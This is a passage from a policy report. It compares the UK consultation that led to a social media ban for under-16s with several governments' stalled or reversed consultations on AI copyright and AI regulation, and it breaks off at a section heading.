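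The panels were nevertheless the best part of the design, because they show how far the volunteers who answered the open surveys differed from the population. Savanta's *Children's Wellbeing Online* compares the panels with the two shorter open surveys, which used the same questions. Among parents, 76% of the panel agreed that social media should have a minimum age of at least 16, compared with 91% of the volunteers. The gap was much wider when Savanta asked parents to rank three approaches. Only 16% of the panel put a blanket ban first, compared with 63% of the volunteers. The panel's most popular first choice was a minimum age for the riskiest functions (44%), followed by limits on time (31%).

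Young people were less keen. In the panel, 29% supported a full ban for under-16s, while 48% thought under-16s should be allowed on some platforms but not others. Much of the support for a full ban came from people too old to be affected by it, with 40% of those aged 16 to 21 in favour, compared with only 17% of those aged 13 to 15. Among the young volunteers, 19% supported a full ban.

Most parents wanted an age limit of 16, but a representative sample of parents preferred narrower measures when given the choice. These findings are compatible, since someone can support one rule and still prefer another. Parents and young people in the panels agreed most on restricting particular features, which about three-quarters of each group thought would make children safer.

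In public, ministers quoted the figures for volunteer respondents. DSIT's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) said that nine in ten parents backed the ban and that two-thirds of young people would keep under-16s off at least some platforms. The panel figures were 76% for parents and 77% for young people. Using the volunteer figures therefore exaggerated parents' support and understated young people's, which looks more like carelessness than a consistent attempt to mislead.

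Kendall began quoting results in an interview on 28 May, two days after the consultation closed. The government then published the underlying numbers in *Parental support for a social media minimum age of 16* (2026). Of the parents who answered the relevant question in the full questionnaire, 89% wanted a legal minimum age. Only those parents were asked whether it should be at least 16, and 96% of them agreed, or about 85% of all the parents who answered the first question.

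### Which parts got an answer

The ban was the quickest and most prominent result, but the government also had to answer the consultation's other questions. The table shows the position in early December 2026, using the five outcomes from the first section. It draws mainly on DSIT's July response, updated with later announcements.

| Topic | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Social media for under-16s | Ban starts on 26 May 2027 | Rule adopted |
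| Mobile phones in schools | Guidance became statutory on 29 June 2026 | Rule adopted |
| Livestreaming and contact with strangers, for under-16s | Regulations due by May 2027 | Commitment to a rule, with a date |
| Overnight limits and autoplay, for ages 16 and 17 | Overnight limits on by default, autoplay off by default; regulations due by May 2027 | Commitment to a rule, with a date |
| Sexualised chatbots, for under-18s | Age limit promised | Commitment to a rule, with no start date |
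| Breaks from chatbots, for under-18s | Breaks promised; length and frequency undecided | Commitment to a rule, with no start date |
| Chatbots that give harmful mental health advice | Consider all options, including bans | Open-ended deferral |
| Age limit for VPNs | Rejected because of privacy, security and doubtful benefit | Reasoned refusal |
| Raising the age of consent for data use from 13 | Monitor the effects of the ban first | Open-ended deferral |
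| Mandatory labels on AI content | No answer in July; taskforce in December | Silence, then open-ended deferral |

Virtual private networks (VPNs) can hide a user's location, so a child could use one to get around British age checks. DSIT decided against age limits for VPNs after charities and companies warned that the limits would expose more people's data and push children towards riskier products. It promised to review the matter within a year of the ban taking effect.

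The consultation came closer to justifying inaction on the age at which children can consent to the use of their data. In the full questionnaire, 54% of respondents wanted to raise this age to 16, and 12% wanted to keep it at 13. DSIT declined to raise it "at this stage", partly to consider alternatives that respondents had proposed, and set no date for returning to the question. Ministers had a substantive reason to wait, because a ban on under-16s might make the change unnecessary.

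The chatbot measures had strong support too, with 84% of parents and 83% of those aged 16 to 21 in the panels wanting minimum ages for chatbots. DSIT promised in June that companion chatbots designed for sexual relationships would be closed to under-18s, and in July it added compulsory breaks for under-18s on other chatbots. But it had not worked out how long or how frequent the breaks should be, and it said regulations would define a chatbot "in due course". Kendall said in her foreword that further regulations would follow within a year, but she did not name the chatbot rules among them. DCMS's December list of regulations due by May 2027 does not include the chatbot rules either.

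Labelling is the clearest case of an unanswered demand. Savanta and its partners held seven events around the UK, where more than 200 people aged 10 to 18 discussed and designed their own proposals. In a summary for young people, Savanta reported that mandatory labels on AI-generated content were their most consistent practical demand. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, objected that the government's response never mentions labelling. He is right about the July response, which contains neither a labelling measure nor a reason for rejecting one, only plans to help children recognise AI content for themselves. His title is less accurate, because the demand came from people at the events, not from the 14,000 who completed surveys.

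One likely reason for the silence is that DSIT had not listed labelling among the measures it was consulting on. The government had asked about labelling in the copyright consultation instead, which led only to the promise of a taskforce. DCMS announced the taskforce on 8 December in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), but gave no date for its recommendations.

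The main purpose of that announcement was to open another consultation, on chatbots and illegal content. British online safety law covers a chatbot if it searches the internet or lets users share what it produces. It may not cover one that only generates its own replies, even if the risk is similar. Ofcom ran into this gap when it investigated the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, because it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already gives the government a power to close the gap, and the consultation asks which services to cover and what to require of them. Ministers also took the power before consulting in the case of the social media ban. The consultation on chatbots runs for seven weeks, until 26 January 2027, and DCMS says it will lay regulations later that year.

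### Had ministers already decided?

The timing suggests that the consultation may have been a formality. Ministers announced the powers two weeks before it opened and quoted results two days after it closed. They then announced the ban while they were still waiting for much of the evidence they had commissioned.

Some of that evidence was directly relevant to the decision. DSIT was running a four-week trial with about 300 teenagers, some of whom removed social media apps while others had a daily limit or an overnight curfew. It published the results on 14 July, a month after announcing the ban. Savanta had also recommended that ministers base any final policy on a later version of its report, which would add the youth events and a survey of teachers. An independent panel of academics had not finished its work either. Its preliminary view was that social media does known harm, particularly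 to young people at high risk, but that the average negative effect across the population is small.

Several facts suggest that ministers had not already decided on a ban. The new power covered a range of restrictions, and taking a power does not oblige a minister to use it. The launch announcement, *Landmark consultation seeks views on major measures to protect children*, recorded charities' warnings against a blanket ban and said the consultation also covered other measures. Ministers may lawfully favour an outcome when they consult, and the refusal to restrict VPNs suggests they kept an open mind on at least some questions.

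The UK Parliament petition *Do not ban social media for under 16s* opened on 11 February and eventually gathered 217,682 signatures. In its reply of 4 March, the government cited the petition as evidence that opinion was divided and that there was "still no consensus on how" to act. It promised a "short, sharp consultation", with no delay afterwards. The petition's size is weak evidence that ministers ignored known opposition, because it passed 100,000 signatures only on the day they announced the ban, and more than half of the signatures came on that day or later.

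Opposition politicians said that political pressure had pushed the government into acting. On 8 June, a week before the announcement, the Liberal Democrat MP Munira Wilson told the Commons that Starmer had been disengaged from the subject for months and had then suddenly changed his position, which she attributed to a coming ballot in Makerfield and a rebellion in his party (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Laura Trott, the Conservative education spokesperson, later said that her party had to drag the government into acting. Both had an interest in saying so. But if Wilson was right, ministers settled on the ban late and for electoral reasons, rather than before they consulted.

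By February, ministers had committed to acting quickly, and a ban was clearly one of the likely results. The published record does not show when they chose it, or whether any response could have changed their minds. A quick decision alone is poor evidence of bad faith, because officials had been preparing their analysis before the deadline. According to DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026), they ran an AI tool over roughly the first 12,000 responses about halfway through the consultation.

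### Australia's faster decision

Australia had gone from bill to law in less time than Britain spent consulting. Its government introduced a bill for a minimum age of 16 in November 2024, a Senate committee gave the public about a day to make submissions, and Parliament passed the bill before the end of the month. The ban took effect in December 2025. Respondents had little chance to change the decision to have a ban, because the bill was already finished and the government wanted to pass it within days.

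The Australian law gave British ministers a working definition of the services to ban. In June DSIT said it would aim to use the same model, which covers services that are meant for social interaction, let users post material and have features such as algorithmic feeds. It also listed the ten services that Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered to be covered by the rules. DCMS expects Britain's ban to cover nine of those ten.

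Early evidence from Australia shows that a ban is easier to pass than to enforce. Charities and other groups told DSIT that companies' compliance remained low. Others feared that children would move to less safe parts of the internet. DSIT also cited a March 2026 update from the Australian regulator as evidence that many children had kept their accounts and that some were evading the restrictions. These findings cover only access during the law's first few months, so they cannot show whether children who leave social media sleep better or feel happier.

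DSIT concluded that Britain needed stronger age checks. These may help, but DSIT also reported a survey by the charity Internet Matters which found that children most commonly got past age checks by entering a false birth date or borrowing someone else's account. In Savanta's panel, 48% of young people expected children to try to get around a ban. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, will fund studies of the British ban's effect on mental health among tens of thousands of teenagers, so ministers will get their best evidence on the policy after it has started.

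### The two British consultations compared

The same government department faced divided respondents and incomplete evidence in both consultations. On copyright, ministers gave these as reasons for not choosing an option. On social media, they acknowledged in March that there was no consensus, and in June that nobody knew for certain whether heavy use causes poor mental health. They still announced a ban. Disagreement and uncertainty therefore cannot by themselves explain why the copyright consultation ended in inaction. The table compares the two consultations on the six conditions set out in the first section.

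| Condition | AI and copyright | Children's online safety |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | A new exception would need legislation | Ministers obtained a power to make regulations while the consultation was under way |
| Deadline | Nine months by law to publish a report, but none to choose an option | A public promise to set out next steps by the summer |
| Specific draft | Four options, one of them preferred, but no draft law | Questions about a minimum age, no draft regulations, but an Australian law to copy |
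| Conflict of interests | Creators want payment for what developers want free | Parents and young people disagree about a ban but agree on restricting risky features; platforms lose young users |
| Who gains from the default | Developers that train abroad; right holders keep a strong right that is hard to use | Platforms, which keep their young users |
| One department in charge | Two departments and the Intellectual Property Office | DSIT led, then DCMS |

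The cases differ on nearly every row, so the comparison cannot show which condition mattered most. The power to act is an obvious candidate, and the nude-image measure, which lacked such a power and has no date, fits that explanation. But ministers asked for the power over social media because they already wanted to act quickly, so the same political pressure may have produced both the power and the speed. The deadlines also had different origins, since ministers set their own for the ban, while opponents in Parliament imposed the copyright deadline on the government.

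The effect of popularity is just as hard to separate from that of the other factors. Three-quarters of a representative sample of parents supported an age limit of 16, and the burden fell largely on a few foreign companies. On copyright, the government had no comparable measure of public opinion, and any choice would have hurt an industry it was trying to help.

The chatbot measures are a slightly closer comparison because they came out of the same consultation, under the same department, and also had wide support, but they still have no start date. For the ban, officials could adapt a definition and a list of services that another country was already using, whereas for chatbot breaks they had to work out the rule themselves. That suggests a ready-made rule helped, but the ban also had far more political attention, and these cases do not show how much each contributed.

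## Why have other governments' copyright consultations stalled, settled or reversed?

Like Britain, Canada has consulted on copyright and AI training without choosing a rule. India proposed making developers pay creators, who could not have refused the use of their work, but has not taken the plan further. Australia ruled out a free exception for AI training in October 2025, but within a year ministers were consulting on plans to let developers use any work whose owner had not objected. Japan and Hong Kong reached clearer results without changing their statutes.

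### What Australia ruled out in 2025

In Australia, as in Britain, training a model on works without permission usually infringes copyright, and developers have no broad fair use defence, as the law firm Hamilton Locke explains in *No free pass for AI* (2026). In 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, suggested a new defence for text and data mining. Some technology companies wanted a broad exception, but creative organisations did not.

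That October, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, rejected the idea and explained why in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*. She said an exception would let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission", and that ruling it out gave creators certainty.

Her announcement also raised the question of whether developers who could not have the works free should be able to buy access through a collective scheme or should go on negotiating with owners. According to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*, this was the first time Australia had really focused on a paid collective licence for AI. Rowland's department published a consultation paper with three options and took submissions until 11 December 2025. The law firm Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025) summarises the paper's arguments for and against each option.

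Option A was to keep the existing law, which is voluntary licensing. This would avoid rewriting a complex statute based on guesses about a fast-moving technology. But finding and paying every owner takes time and money, which is especially hard for a small developer, and some material would probably never become available.

Option B was a compulsory statutory licence, under which Parliament would permit developers to use copyright material and owners would receive a fee. Australian schools and governments already copy works under licences of this kind. A developer would need a single licence for each category of material, and creators too small to negotiate would receive some payment. However, owners could not refuse permission or hold out for a better price. Some developers also disliked the idea, because competitors abroad might be able to use the same material for free.

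Option C was an extended collective licence. A collecting society, which licenses works and distributes royalties for its members, would agree terms with a developer. The law would then extend the licence to owners of the same kind of work who had never joined the society. Those owners could opt out and negotiate for themselves, but if many did, the licence would be worth less to developers. British officials could not forecast opt-outs either.

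The replies did not divide neatly between technology and the arts. The technology trade body AIIA (2025) supported option A and said the other two would disrupt a developing market and deter investment. The Copyright Agency, which collects royalties for writers, artists and publishers, argued in its *Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright and AI Consultation Paper’* (2025) that existing law already allowed a vast range of licences. Screenrights (2025), which collects royalties for film and television, preferred option C because smaller copyright holders find it hard to license their work.

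A technology group's support for the existing law has a plausible explanation. Once ministers had ruled out an exception that would let companies train without paying, voluntary licensing was probably the cheapest remaining option for companies that train their models abroad, since they could carry on as before. Voluntary licensing offers much less to a company that wants to train in Australia.

### The leaked plans of 2026

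Ministers at first stood by the refusal, repeating it in an April 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry that is quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). By July, AI companies were offering to build data centres in Australia, and copyright had become part of the negotiation. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) reported one such offer. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the companies as seeking a copyright "carve-out" and the governing Labor Party as split. According to Hamilton Locke, however, Anthropic had not asked for an exemption but had complained that it could not efficiently identify and license so many small rights holders.

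In a speech on 15 July, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to settle the matter in creators' favour. He promised a national AI framework, a new Office of AI in his own department and legislation in early 2027. He also said no company should train AI on Australian works without the artist's control, including over "the price and value of their work", and called anything less theft. His accompanying release, *AI in Australia's interests*, repeated the promise of control but did not explain what control would mean in law.

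Two months later David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled confidential government papers titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the two models they proposed. In one, a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material that was not digitally protected. In the other, developers would sign licences with collecting societies and similar organisations, and the licences would also cover creators who were not members, much as in option C. Under both models, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

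Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called this a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens accused ministers of consulting secretly to appease technology companies. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

Later accounts of the plan differ. By mid-November, Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) described the two options as a minimum number of deals or a payment into a central fund for creators. Ministers may have changed the plan after the leak, or different people may have seen different versions. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, has proposed a detailed version of the fund. Its chief executive explains in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI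 training in Australia* that developers would buy a training permit from the government, Australian rights holders could opt out, and a separate fund would support creators. In return, companies would be certain that copyright did not restrict their training.

Suppose an illustrator in Hobart belongs to no collecting society and posts her drawings online. Under voluntary licensing, a developer that wants to train in Australia must ask her permission, and will probably leave her work out because asking costs more than her drawings are worth. Under a statutory licence, the developer may use them, and she is owed part of a fee if someone can trace her. An extended collective licence gives the developer the same access but lets her withdraw her work. Under the model based on a minimum number of deals, the developer might sign with several publishers and record companies and then copy her drawings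 too, unless she had protected them. She would have no contract and so no agreed payment, although a fund could compensate her.

### Who opposes the Australian models

Most of the public opposition has come from rights holders. In a letter to Albanese, more than 60 signatories in publishing, music and photography argued that the plans would reverse the ordinary rule of copyright by letting companies take works unless owners objected, and said they expected the plans to destroy the market for voluntary licences (News/Media Alliance, 2026). The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, made a similar case against statutory licences, extended collective licences and quotas of deals.

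Both letters cite international treaties, several of which contain the "three-step test". This test allows a country to make exceptions to copyright only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner's interests. The News/Media Alliance letter asserts a clear violation but does not apply the test to any particular model, which would have been difficult because the government had published no draft.

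The Digital Creators Coalition argues that reserving the fund for Australians would breach Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment of American copyright owners. If that is right, the government would have to share the fund with foreign rights holders, and local artists would receive less of the money that is supposed to make the scheme acceptable to them.

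Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, warned that overseas owners might also bring a constitutional challenge, because the Commonwealth may acquire property only "on just terms". He wants AI companies to negotiate commercial agreements and courts to resolve disputes. Sims led the work on an earlier Australian code that made Google and Meta pay news publishers, so he has reason to believe that large technology companies will bargain under pressure. But those negotiations involved two companies and an organised industry, and individual illustrators are much harder to bring into negotiations.

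| Model | Can a creator refuse? | Known positions |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licensing | Yes | AIIA, the Digital Creators Coalition and Sims support it; some developers say they cannot license from so many small owners |
| Statutory licence | No | AIIA and the Digital Creators Coalition oppose it |
| Extended collective licence | Only by opting out | Screenrights supports it; AIIA, the Digital Creators Coalition and the News/Media Alliance signatories oppose it |
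| Minimum number of deals | Only by protecting the work | Sims, the Digital Creators Coalition and the News/Media Alliance signatories oppose it |
| Central fund | Only by opting out, in Good Ancestors' version | Good Ancestors proposes a version; Sims, the Digital Creators Coalition and the News/Media Alliance signatories oppose a fund |

A parliamentary committee on AI sided with creators in November. It found that they must keep control of their work, according to *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) by APRA AMCOS, the society that collects royalties for songwriters. By then APRA AMCOS was running a public campaign called "Not theirs to take", whose supporters included the Australian Society of Authors and The Guardian. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) also backs the campaign. The committee also supported paying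 creators, and a large law firm is exploring a class action, but Bansal's *AI is learning from creators’ work* (2026) notes that neither development resolves the hard question yet. Ministers have not announced which model they will choose, and the legislation is due in early 2027.

### What made the first decision reversible

Rowland had ruled out only a text and data mining exception, which she described as free and requiring no permission. She had not ruled out other ways of training without individual consent, such as a scheme in which developers pay but creators lose much of their power to refuse. Option B in her consultation paper would have removed that power completely, so such a scheme had been possible from the start. Creators who took the October announcement as a promise about consent read more into it than it contained.

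Albanese's July promise is much harder to reconcile with the leaked papers. An extended licence leaves artists some collective control because a collecting society can bargain over price for them. But an artist whose work becomes available because a developer has signed enough contracts with other people has no say over the price and can only withdraw the work. Ministers could argue that this opt-out is a form of control, but few people listening to the speech would have understood the promise that way.

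Ministers could also reopen the question easily. Their refusal left the law unchanged, so Parliament had no new statute to repeal, and a press release does not bind the ministers who issue it. Meanwhile, the companies that wanted a change could now offer investment. Australasian Lawyer reported expectations that AI could attract $150 billion of data centre investment over the next decade. OpenAI's head of global policy, who met officials in September, said the company was not ready to discuss local training until it could get past the copyright barriers. The timing is consistent with investment having revived the question, but the published record does not show why ministers changed their minds, or whether all of them did.

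More than one department was also now handling the question. Rowland still ran the copyright consultation, but the new framework, the Office of AI and the promised bill came from the prime minister's department. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said there would be a "stalemate" without government leadership. An attorney-general may be content to leave copyright law as it is, but an industry minister who wants to attract data centres has a reason to keep looking for an alternative.

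The public never had a chance to comment on one part of the result, the idea of a minimum number of deals. It was not among the three options in the 2025 consultation paper, and ministers took it to selected groups in confidence. Most rights holders had to respond to leaked screenshots and press reports, which is less information than Britain's Gunning principles would call for, although those principles do not apply in Australia.

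According to the Digital Creators Coalition, the Productivity Commission now recommends a three-year delay before any specific AI exception. If the government took that advice and said what evidence it would collect in the meantime, the wait would be more orderly and have an end date. Instead, the government has promised a bill by a set date without publishing the copyright rule the bill will contain. That deadline may force ministers to decide on copyright, or they may leave it out of the bill and proceed with the rest.

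### Canada's silence

Canada consulted on copyright and AI in 2021 and again from October 2023 to January 2024, after chatbots had made the subject much more pressing. In the second consultation, the government asked whether the law should allow text and data mining, who owns works made with AI, and who is liable when a system's output infringes copyright.

In February 2025 the government published "What We Heard", a summary of the replies. Creative groups opposed an exception and wanted developers to obtain consent and pay, while technology companies wanted the law to make clear that they could train without a licence. The summary made no recommendations and gave no date for a decision.

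An election that spring explains some of the delay. The new government appointed a minister for artificial intelligence, who promised in the summer of 2025 to deal with copyright. But the 50-page national AI strategy that appeared in June 2026 did not contain the word "copyright", according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026). The government's "stay tuned" response was an open-ended deferral.

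The delay does not count as sanctioned inaction, though, because the strategy, unlike the British report, gave no reason for it. This makes the delay harder to challenge, since critics who think ministers have misread the consultation replies have no official interpretation to dispute.

Canada splits responsibility for copyright policy between its industry and culture departments, much as Britain did. The Canadian government also never stated a preferred option, so there was no proposal for respondents to defeat or officials to withdraw. A group of news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024, and the court may decide how existing law applies before the government does.

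### The US Copyright Office can advise but not decide

The US Copyright Office registers works and advises Congress. In August 2023 it opened an inquiry into AI that covered training, the ownership of AI output and imitations of real people. The inquiry was only a request for information, and the office received more than 10,000 comments.

The office nevertheless answered its own questions, in three reports:

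- In July 2024 it recommended a new federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance.
- In January 2025 it concluded that existing law could handle the ownership of AI output. Copyright protects what a human author contributes, and a prompt alone is generally not enough.
- In May 2025 it released an advance version of its report on training. Some training would be fair use and some would not, depending on what developers copied, where they got it, what they used it for and how the result affected the market. It advised the government to let licensing develop without intervention for the time being, and suggested considering extended collective licensing if the market failed for particular kinds of work.

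Only the US Copyright Office's conclusion on ownership had much immediate effect, because the office controls registration and can refuse to register a work without a human author. Congress would have to pass the law it recommended on digital replicas. Judges decide whether training counts as fair use, and they may find the office's report on training persuasive or ignore it. The Trump administration dismissed the head of the office the day after that report came out, and she challenged the dismissal in court. Her dismissal raised doubts about how much weight the report would carry, but even a final version with full political support would not have been legally binding.

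Courts are slow to give a general answer on whether training AI on copyrighted works is lawful. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training within days of each other, but for different reasons. One considered training on lawfully bought books clearly fair use. The other thought training would often be unlawful, but ruled for Meta because the authors who had sued it had argued their case badly. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that rights holders filed eight more AI copyright lawsuits that month.

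The inquiry ended in reasoned advice, and the law on training stayed as uncertain as before. It was productive if the reports count as outcomes, but developers still do not know what they may copy. The advice has, however, had some influence abroad, including in India.

### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's industry department proposed a mandatory licence that would let AI developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Copyright owners would not be able to refuse or opt out. Developers would pay royalties from the revenue of their commercial AI systems to a central body, which would distribute them to creators. The committee invited comments on this detailed plan, so respondents knew what they were being asked to accept.

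The Digital Creators Coalition says that the US government, creative groups and the technology sector overwhelmingly opposed India's licensing plan, and that India has not moved forward with it. The coalition is not neutral, because it campaigned against such licences, but the technology sector's own statements confirm that sector's opposition. Nasscom, the main Indian technology association, argued in February 2026 that India had not yet studied its licensing market. It cited the US Copyright Office's advice to let that market mature before intervening.

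A compulsory licence gives developers access and pays creators, but each side loses what it cares about most. Creators can no longer refuse the use of their work or set a price, and developers must pay for training they believe should be free. A specific draft therefore made the proposal easier to reject, whereas having a draft social media rule to borrow from Australia helped British ministers act quickly.

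India's decision on training is best described as unfinished. The government has not adopted the licence and, according to the coalition, has not announced that it has rejected it.

### Japan and Hong Kong kept their laws

Japan legislated before the current dispute began. A 2018 amendment to its copyright act lets people copy works for data analysis and similar purposes, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the works express. The exception does not apply where copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. When image generators and chatbots spread, artists wanted to know where those limits lay.

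A committee of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published draft guidance in January 2024 and received nearly 25,000 comments in about three weeks. The final guidance, finished in March, keeps the exception but explains when it may not apply. The exception does not cover training a model on one illustrator's drawings in order to reproduce their creative expression. It may also not cover copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Anyone may still use an artist's general style.

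Japan's consultation led to a decision, although it doesn't fit neatly into the five outcomes. The agency declined to seek a new law, explained why, and published a detailed interpretation of the existing one, which courts may follow but don't have to. It could move quickly because it did not need Parliament and because the statute had already settled who could copy by default. Artists who wanted a consent requirement lost, and Japan finished the consultation by leaving that disagreement, the largest one, out of it.

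In 2024 Hong Kong's government proposed a copyright exception that would cover commercial text and data mining. Rights holders replied that existing law and voluntary licensing were flexible enough, and the government concluded that there was "no pressing need" to legislate. It plans to publish best-practice guidelines, according to Creative First, a site that campaigns for the screen industries. This is close to a reasoned refusal, because the government gave up its preferred option and named voluntary licensing as the alternative, whereas Britain withdrew its support for an exception but kept the question open.

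### Europe is consulting on a rule it already has

The European Union adopted an opt-out exception in 2019. Article 3 of its copyright directive lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access, and Article 4 lets anyone else do so unless the owner has reserved the right. The European Commission has to review the directive, and in 2026 it held a targeted consultation, which seeks views mainly from groups with a direct interest.

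One reply came from Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of free licences. Its *Key Issues* (2026) says that there is still no agreed standard for opt-outs, that developers ignore existing tools such as robots.txt, and that even developers willing to comply struggle to tell which works are opted out. It asks for a common standard, an EU register of opt-outs, and clearer and broader rights for research. The News/Media Alliance signatories also find fault with the current system, but they oppose opt-outs altogether, saying that European experience proves they do not work.

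The Commission's consultation has not yet led to a proposal, so it is too early to classify its outcome. But it is a warning for Britain and Australia, where ministers have considered similar opt-outs, because the EU chose its opt-out seven years ago and is still working out how owners can object in a machine-readable form.

### Comparing the outcomes

| Government | Outcome on training by early December 2026 | Conditions that may have mattered |
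|---|---|---|
| Australia | Reasoned refusal of a free exception, then a new consultation; no model chosen | Offers of investment; several ministers involved; a bill due in early 2027 but no public draft |
| Canada | Open-ended deferral | No preferred option or deadline; two departments share the subject |
| United States | Advice from the Copyright Office; law left to Congress and the courts | The office lacks the power to change the law |
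| Japan | Existing exception kept, with new guidance | A statute already in place; an agency able to interpret it; a specific draft |
| Hong Kong | Reasoned refusal of a commercial exception | Rights holders content with existing law; guidelines need no legislation |
| India | Silence on a mandatory licence | A specific draft that both industries opposed |
| European Union | Consultation on reform still under way | An existing opt-out that is hard to use |

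The governments that reached a clear answer on AI training did so without passing a new law, which fits the idea that consultations are more likely to lead to decisions when the government already has the power to act. But these governments also avoided taking an existing right away from anyone. Changing a default visibly takes something from one group, while keeping it disappoints people who never had what they were asking for. There are too few cases to tell whether Japan and Hong Kong moved faster because they needed no legislation or because they took no rights away.

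Canada could have kept its default just as easily, but it has not announced even that decision. Someone still has to be responsible for making an easy decision, and nothing in the Canadian consultation required anyone to report back with an answer.

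## Why did planned laws on AI models fail to follow from consultation?

Australia, Britain and Canada each planned a law on AI itself, separate from copyright and online safety, but none had passed one by December 2026. The plans faded as ministers and governments changed, and as politicians worried more about losing investment or angering the United States. Disagreement among respondents explains little of this. American officials answered two consultations of their own within months, but neither was meant to produce a law.

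| Consultation | Open for comment | Responses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI | June–August 2023 | 510 | Promise to regulate in January 2024, later dropped |
| Australia, mandatory guardrails | September–October 2024 | Over 300 | Guardrails dropped; narrower duties announced, no bill yet |
| Britain, AI white paper | March–June 2023 | Over 400 | Existing regulators in charge; no bill on powerful models |
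| Canada, AI strategy | October 2025 | Over 11,300 | Several targeted laws promised; no general AI law |
| United States, open model weights | February–March 2024 | 332 | Advice to monitor, not restrict |
| United States, AI Action Plan | February–March 2025 | About 10,000 | Plan published in July 2025 |

### Australia's guardrails

In June 2023 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked the public how the government should support responsible AI. It received 510 submissions and held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables. According to its *Australian Government’s interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*, respondents called for further guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for unforeseen risks from the most powerful models.

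The government accepted the main point in January 2024. It concluded that existing laws did not adequately address the risks and decided to regulate rather than rely only on voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024). It had not yet chosen between amending existing laws and taking another route.

A second, much more specific consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails for the companies that develop or use it, and several ways to make the guardrails compulsory. An employer that used AI to sort job applications, for example, might have had to test the system, let a person overrule it and tell applicants how it was used.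 The Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) justified the plan by saying that the earlier consultations had shown the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose". The department received more than 300 submissions on the guardrails, according to its *Published responses* page.

In January 2025 the industry minister, Ed Husic, said the government was in "the final stages" of the work. According to Riley's *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump*, the government then paused the plan because the new Trump administration was heading in the opposite direction. After the May election Husic lost his ministry in a factional deal, and Tim Ayres replaced him.

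That August the Productivity Commission urged ministers to treat AI laws as "a last resort", and Startup Daily (2025) reported that Labor's members of parliament were split. Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025) explains that the commission objected to the guardrails partly because they did not separate out high-risk uses that existing law already handled adequately. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, promised a review of gaps in the law before the government considered an AI Act. InnovationAus' *All quiet on the mandatory guardrail front* observed that the review seemed to continue analysis the government had already spent two years on under Husic.

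Ministers settled the matter in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), published on 2 December. They wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and a new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise regulators. The government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this approach "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*. Ministers also abandoned a planned AI advisory body, Startup Daily reported that month. In a March 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) put the institute's initial budget at A$29.8 million over four years and said the institute would not be a regulator.

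The plan's reason for relying on existing law is that regulators already know their sectors and can respond flexibly. But it never mentions the mandatory guardrails or explains why ministers no longer accepted their own finding that existing law was inadequate. The outcome is therefore closer to abandonment than to a reasoned refusal. It was not sanctioned inaction either, because ministers did not cite the consultations as a reason to hold back, and could hardly have done so after citing them as a reason to act.

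### Who or what stopped the guardrails?

Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the government dropped the proposal "with almost no explanation" when Ayres replaced Husic as minister. The guardrails may well have lost their main defender when Husic left. But Riley reported the pause while Husic was still in office, so the change of minister cannot be the whole explanation.

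Husic blames American pressure. "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump", he told ABC News (2026), adding that the government was already under attack from Trump and Elon Musk over its social media laws and chose to avoid another fight. Ayres disputes this account. Husic has a motive to portray his successors as timid because he lost his job as minister, but Riley gave much the same explanation before that happened. Still, Australia went ahead with its social media ban despite the American criticism. Pressure from an ally may stop a plan that already divides the governing party, but not one the party is determined to carry out.

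The economic case against new laws was also gaining support. The Productivity Commission expected AI to raise productivity considerably, and ministers wanted investment in data centres. This explanation is hard to separate from the American one, because the companies with the money to invest were largely American. Lack of parliamentary time is a much less convincing explanation, because the government had no published bill waiting for debate. Ministers did not say that respondents were too divided, and the more important split appears to have been inside the Labor Party.

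### A security breach brings regulation back

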